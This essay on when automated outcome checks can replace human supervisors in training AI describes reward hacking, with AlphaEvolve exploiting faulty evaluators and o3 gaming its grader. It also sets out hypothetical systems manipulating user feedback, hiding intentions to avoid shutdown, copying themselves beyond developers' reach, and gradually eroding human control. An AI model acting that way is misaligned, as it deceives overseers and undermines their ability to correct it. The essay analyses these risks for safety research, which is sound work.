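Training on checked answers added 15 points in mathematics. It added fewer than 6 points on one test of open-ended requests and lowered the score on the other by almost 4. The last stage, which directly rewarded good responses to open-ended requests, added less than 2 points in mathematics but about 25 and 17 on the open-ended tests. For this model, skill at checked tasks carried over only weakly to open-ended requests. Some of the final gain may come from learning to write answers that language models rate highly, since a language model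 also graded the tests.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models and found that most of those with strong mathematical results had not made similar gains on other tasks. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made them worse. How a model learns mathematics therefore seems to affect its other abilities. But many of the other tasks had answer keys, so the study is only limited evidence about work that people must judge.

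A more recent case, from programming, is SWE-2, which Cognition made by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on both Terminal-Bench 4, which uses tests, and FrontierCode 1.1, which adds maintainers' standards. On FrontierCode 2.0, it scored 23.9%, compared with 17.7% for Kimi K3. The extra training improved more than the ability to pass tests, unless Cognition's experience of writing FrontierCode influenced how it trained SWE-2. But the comparison does not separate the effect of checked rewards from that of any other rewards, and FrontierCode's blockers include many tests.

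METR checked whether models were improving faster on tests than in maintainers' judgment, as might happen if developers trained mostly on what programs can check. Across the five models it studied, scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. On one of the three projects, scores based on maintainers' decisions rose faster than test scores. METR found a clear gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, but could not determine whether it is growing.

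## Theoretical arguments about when an outcome check can replace a supervisor

The tests in METR's study could show whether a change to a program worked, but not whether its maintainers should accept it. Supervisors provide the judgments used to train a system, and they also decide whether its work is fit to use. An outcome check may be able to replace them in training while people still approve the work. How much the check can take over depends on six conditions.

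### Six conditions

The check has to define success or match it closely. Random errors in a score do limited harm. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the best is on average about 3.2 points above the mean in true quality, and the one with the highest score is about 2.3 points above it, which is still a large improvement. Errors that a system can produce on purpose are far worse, and they can make a score a bad target even if it tracks quality well in ordinary attempts. If an hour of real work adds one point to the score and an hour spent exploiting a flaw in the checker adds two, a system that maximises its score will spend every hour on the flaw.

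Checking also has to be cheaper than finding the answer. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, costs g to make and costs c to check, the expected cost of one success is

(g + c) / p.

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs 10 cents, a success costs $110 in total when each check costs 1 cent, and $100,100 when each check is a $100 expert review. An answer key makes checking almost free, but somebody has to solve the problems first. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* therefore distinguishes between problems whose solutions a program can check directly and training problems with known answers. AlphaEvolve's search for sphere arrangements is a problem of the first kind, so its checker could identify an arrangement better than any people had found. A model trained with an answer key can surpass its supervisors only if its skill carries over to problems they have not solved.

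An outcome check can replace a supervisor only if attempts are safe to repeat. If each attempt has a chance h of doing lasting harm, the chance that n attempts do none is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is one in 10,000, this chance is 37% after 10,000 attempts and practically zero after a million. At that rate, AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess would have done lasting harm about 4,400 times.

Results have to arrive soon because a system cannot learn from a result it does not yet have. AlphaZero's network went through 700,000 updates for each of chess, shogi and Go. If each update had required a day's wait, training for one game would have taken more than 1,900 years. Running many attempts at once provides more data for each update but does not shorten the wait.

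For an outcome check to replace a supervisor, partial success has to be visible. A lock with a random 20-digit code takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average to open if it gives no sign of which digits are right. If each digit clicks when it is right, 200 tries are always enough, even though a proposed code is equally easy to check on either lock. A chess result gives no partial credit, but self-play largely makes up for this by giving the program an opponent it can beat about half the time.

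Even a perfectly accurate check can cause trouble if something that matters lies outside the score. Suppose a system divides 100 hours between a quality that the check measures and one that it ignores. It spends x hours on the measured quality, and the user values the result at

√(x(100 − x)).

Raising x from 20 to 50 increases the value from 40 to 50. Raising x further to 80 brings the value back to 40, and at 100 the value is zero. The score rises throughout, so a developer who saw early gains in both could easily expect them to continue.

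### Four tasks

| Condition | Chess | Sorting routine | Drug trial | Advice to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check matches success | Exactly | Exactly for correctness, closely for speed | Closely, if it measures what patients care about | People disagree about what success is |
| Checking is cheaper than finding | Yes | Yes | No, testing a drug usually costs far more than proposing one | Often no check exists |
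| Attempts are safe to repeat | Yes | Yes, on a test machine | Only within strict limits | No |
| Results arrive soon | Yes | Yes | After months or years | After years or decades |
| Partial success is visible | Only through value estimates | Yes | Partly, through early measurements | Rarely, and people read the signs differently |
| The score covers what matters | Yes, if the aim is to win | Not other types of data or readability | Not rare side effects or price | Very little of it |

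An outcome check can provide the signal for training a system to write a sorting routine, and most of the evidence needed to approve the routine. Reviewers cover what the tests leave out, as LLVM's reviewers did.

A drug trial is a good outcome check but a poor source of training rewards. It can show that a drug works when every expert expected it to fail, which is the advantage that outcome checks have over human judgment. But no developer could run millions of trials on patients. An AI system would have to learn from something faster, such as a simulation, and the trial would then check for the simulation's errors. Trials can also miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including a case.

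Advice to a government meets almost none of the conditions for an outcome check. A country follows one policy, so no one can observe what another would have done, and bad luck can ruin a good decision. Suppose one adviser's recommendations turn out well 60% of the time and another's 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 200 comparable decisions from each, and no government makes that many major decisions of one kind. A developer could instead reward the system when ministers like its advice, but the reward would then depend on human ratings again.

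### The verifier's rule

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes a general "law" that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is highly verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the score can rank solutions.

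Andrej Karpathy gives a similar list of conditions in *Verifiability* (2025). An AI system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. Neither list requires the score to cover everything important. That is reasonable, because both describe what AI can learn, not whether people will be happy with the result.

Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers have little reason to adopt a benchmark on which every system scores zero, so benchmarks are not a random sample of checkable tasks.

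A task can be easy to check and still be impossible to learn. If a lock has a random code and only opens or stays shut, no learning method can beat guessing, because each wrong code rules out only itself. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a practical example from RSA encryption, which relies on two large prime numbers being hard to recover from their product. Multiplying the primes confirms an answer in a split second, but Cook calls finding them "practically impossible". Nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist, so the lock is the safer counterexample.

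Wei's rule allows for such cases because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and Wei says that it makes no claim about how much time AI would need. This also makes the rule hard to refute, since any unsolved task might be impossible or might just need longer. Wei also makes a bolder prediction that is easier to test. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that has all five properties. His example is packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, where every attempt gets a graded score. Graded scores can still lead a search into a dead end, which may be why every method in Beck and colleagues' comparison got stuck on the problem about sets of whole numbers.

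A more accurate rule would also include how much the system can learn from a failure and how often it already succeeds, which limited AlphaProof Nexus despite its near-perfect checker. AI can also improve without an exact checker, as its progress on the Remote Labor Index showed. Karpathy attributes progress on unverifiable tasks to imitation or to skills that carry over from elsewhere. According to an unofficial summary of a later talk, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, progress should be fastest on tasks that are also digital and have plenty of data.

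Alperen Keles, whose earlier post on verification Wei recommends, objects that checking is not purely mechanical. A computer can confirm that a program passes its tests, but a person chose what to test, and another person would probably have chosen differently. A task that looks verifiable may therefore depend on a good deal of earlier human judgment.

### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton expect the world to supply rewards for many tasks that have no rulebook. They argue from the history of science that a system that only imitates people would repeat the errors of its time. An AI system trained on expert reasoning 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas.

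This argument strongly supports the claim that new knowledge has to be tested against the world, but it gives weaker support to the claim that rewards can replace judgment. The scientists who overturned old theories also had to decide which experiments were worth running and what the results meant. Silver and Sutton accept that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

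They hope to make that jump with a reward that adapts to the user's feedback. A simple version would be

r = w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ,

where each g is a measurement from the world and each w is its weight. For a user who wants to get fitter, the measurements might be steps, sleep and resting heart rate. The system learns to raise r, while a second, slower process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. If the system recommends so much walking that the user's knees hurt, the user complains and the weight on steps falls.

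An adjustable reward has advantages over a fixed score because nobody has to specify everything that matters in advance, and the user judges the advice after living with its effects. Silver and Sutton compare the adjustments to the way people set goals for one another and change them when somebody exploits a loophole. In their version of a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips would receive a new reward once people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources.

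The proposal depends on timely corrections rather than a correct score at the start. It works if users notice the harm, can still undo it, and give feedback that the system cannot manipulate. Silver and Sutton hope that slow real-world tests, such as drug trials, will limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. They also admit that systems acting alone for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene, that such systems may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

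### Byrnes's reply

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that learning from experience could produce superhuman systems, but argues that user-guided rewards would not make them safe. A capable enough system rewarded for the user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. User feedback would only be another measure to manipulate, because the system could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. If every possible set of weights on these measures leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them does not help.

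Developers currently fix such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and then fail badly, once a system plans well enough to anticipate being switched off and hide its intentions.

Byrnes also sees a problem that a perfect reward would not solve. A system like AlphaZero chooses actions using its own estimates of value, and the true result corrects those estimates only afterwards. In chess, a wrong estimate can lose a game, but if a system overvalued a plan to copy itself out of its developers' reach, the correction would come too late.

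The argument depends heavily on the claim that every set of weights is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples but does not prove. The claim is implausible for weak systems, since a fitness app that overvalues steps can annoy its user but cannot coerce anyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether corrections can keep up as systems become more capable. Silver and Sutton give reasons for hope but no mechanism that would stop a system from influencing its own feedback. Byrnes has no working alternative either, though he thinks one probably exists.

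A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a system that cheats in training does not become very capable. Byrnes replied that ordinary fixes would probably work for language models like o3. He worries about systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are mostly kind because they learned from human writing, so their good behaviour is little evidence about systems that learn mainly from rewards. His view did not seem to have softened by February 2026, when he published the post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

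### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought would avoid relying on outcomes where possible. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that people often trust work because each step makes sense, without having seen the result of similar work. For example, engineers could not launch a thousand versions of the James Webb Space Telescope and keep the design that worked best, but they expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan.

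Process supervision divides a long task into short ones that people can demonstrate or judge. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, reject those with weak methods and summarise the rest. Supervisors would judge each step without having to wait to see whether the person's health improved.

Ought prefers supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes for two reasons. Process supervision can work for policy advice and long-term forecasting, where data on outcomes is scarce or unobtainable, and it gives a system no final score to game. Without process supervision, Stuhlmüller and Byun fear, AI will become much better at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, than at tasks such as governing well.

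But small errors can accumulate. If each step that supervisors approve has a 99% chance of being sound, and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has an 82% chance of containing no unsound steps, and a 200-step task only 13%. An outcome check could reveal that something had gone wrong even if nobody knew which step was at fault. Judging steps in advance also imposes the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe again, since supervisors may reject a step like AlphaZero's odd-looking bishop move.

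Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that systems trained on outcomes have usually performed better in machine learning. A developer can nearly always raise a system's score on a chosen measure by training all its parts together, but parts that were understandable on their own may then stop being so. They expect most systems to fall between these two designs. For example, a system that gives business advice could learn to propose only decisions that look good to a person beforehand, and then use predicted profits to choose between them.

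*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* mentions a later form of the idea, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Training optimises only for the short term, and a supervisor decides whether to approve an action by judging where it will lead. Byrnes observes that the DeepMind researchers who study MONA treat effective strategies that people cannot understand as a danger, whereas Silver and Sutton treat them as the goal. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting for the most capable systems. If he is right, developers will have to give up some capability to keep this kind of supervision.

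### AlphaGo Zero as a model for human judgment

Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human preferences, drew a different lesson from DeepMind's Go programs. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) focuses less on the reward than on the cycle in which search improves on the network's moves and the network is trained on those improvements.

Christiano proposes replacing the network with a system that answers questions, and the search with a way of thinking for longer. Asked whether a city should build a flood barrier, the system might first answer smaller questions about likely flood heights, the barrier's cost and the people it would protect. It would combine those answers into a better one than it could have given immediately. Training would then teach it to give the better answer immediately, and the next round would start from there. If the system began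 with roughly the right aims and thinking for longer preserved them, it could become far more capable without anyone writing down a reward for everything people care about.

Every game of Go has a winner, even if both players are bad, and this result corrects the program's estimates. The question-answering system has no comparable result to correct a wrong view of flood barriers. When the essay reappeared in 2019, Christiano agreed in the comments that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense "better-grounded" than his proposal. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that search can improve a network's judgments and that training can store the improvement, but not that the judgments stay accurate without an outcome check or that the cycle preserves the system's aims. Christiano says that AlphaGo Zero's search would not preserve those aims if it were used to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

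### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's other argument, in *What failure looks like* (2019), is a warning about outcome checks. It contrasts persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. A system can learn persuasion by trying many messages and counting votes, but it cannot learn to help Bob this way because no count shows whether he reached the right decision. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well.

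People already favour goals they can measure over goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by trying far more strategies than people could. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might at first prevent more crime, but later find it easier to hide failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. As society grew more complex, improving them would itself require AI systems trained on something measurable, and people would gradually lose control without any single disaster.

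Institutions have always used imperfect measures, but audits, elections and a free press have often exposed the worst abuses. Christiano's scenario occurs only if the ability to exploit measures grows faster than the ability to repair them. That could happen, but AI could also help people find flaws in a measure.

John Wentworth is more pessimistic about such repairs. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that a close look at most everyday products would reveal flaws that buyers would have paid to avoid but did not think to look for. Makers then have little reason to fix them. On this view, people often miss flaws even when they can inspect the finished result for as long as they like.

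### Whether a more capable system still needs supervision

AlphaZero, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve are evidence that a system can exceed its supervisors' abilities. This requires enough attempts, some early successes to build on, and a check that doesn't need the supervisors to judge each attempt. It doesn't follow that such a system no longer needs supervision, even though a person who overruled AlphaZero's moves would usually make its play worse.

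That further step needs four more premises:

- The score covers everything people care about, or raising it does no damage to the rest.
- The check stays accurate however hard the system searches for ways to pass it.
- The system pursues the same goal in situations where nobody checks the result.
- People can repair any mistake after it comes to light.

In chess, the rules guarantee an accurate result and a lost game does little harm. Elsewhere, such conditions often don't hold. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators, KataGo lost to strategies it had not encountered in training, and o3 increasingly did what it predicted its grader would reward.

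Supervisors also do not need to be better than a system at its task to be useful. The LLVM reviewers did not have to invent a faster sorting routine to discover that AlphaDev's slowed down some other kinds of data. Suppose a share h of a system's actions would cause harm of size H, and supervisors catch a share c of them. They also wrongly block a share b of the good actions, at a cost of L each. If reviewing costs nothing else, supervision is worthwhile when

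h × c × H > (1 − h) × b × L.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the supervisors catch only half of the harmful actions while blocking 5% of the good ones. If a harmful action does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a good one, supervision prevents about 100 times as much damage as it causes. If a harmful action does only 10 times as much, supervision causes more damage than it prevents.

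A more capable system might produce fewer harmful actions, which lowers h and weakens the case for supervision. It might also get better at hiding them, which lowers c. Either change could make supervision look like a waste of effort, but in the second case the harm would continue undetected.
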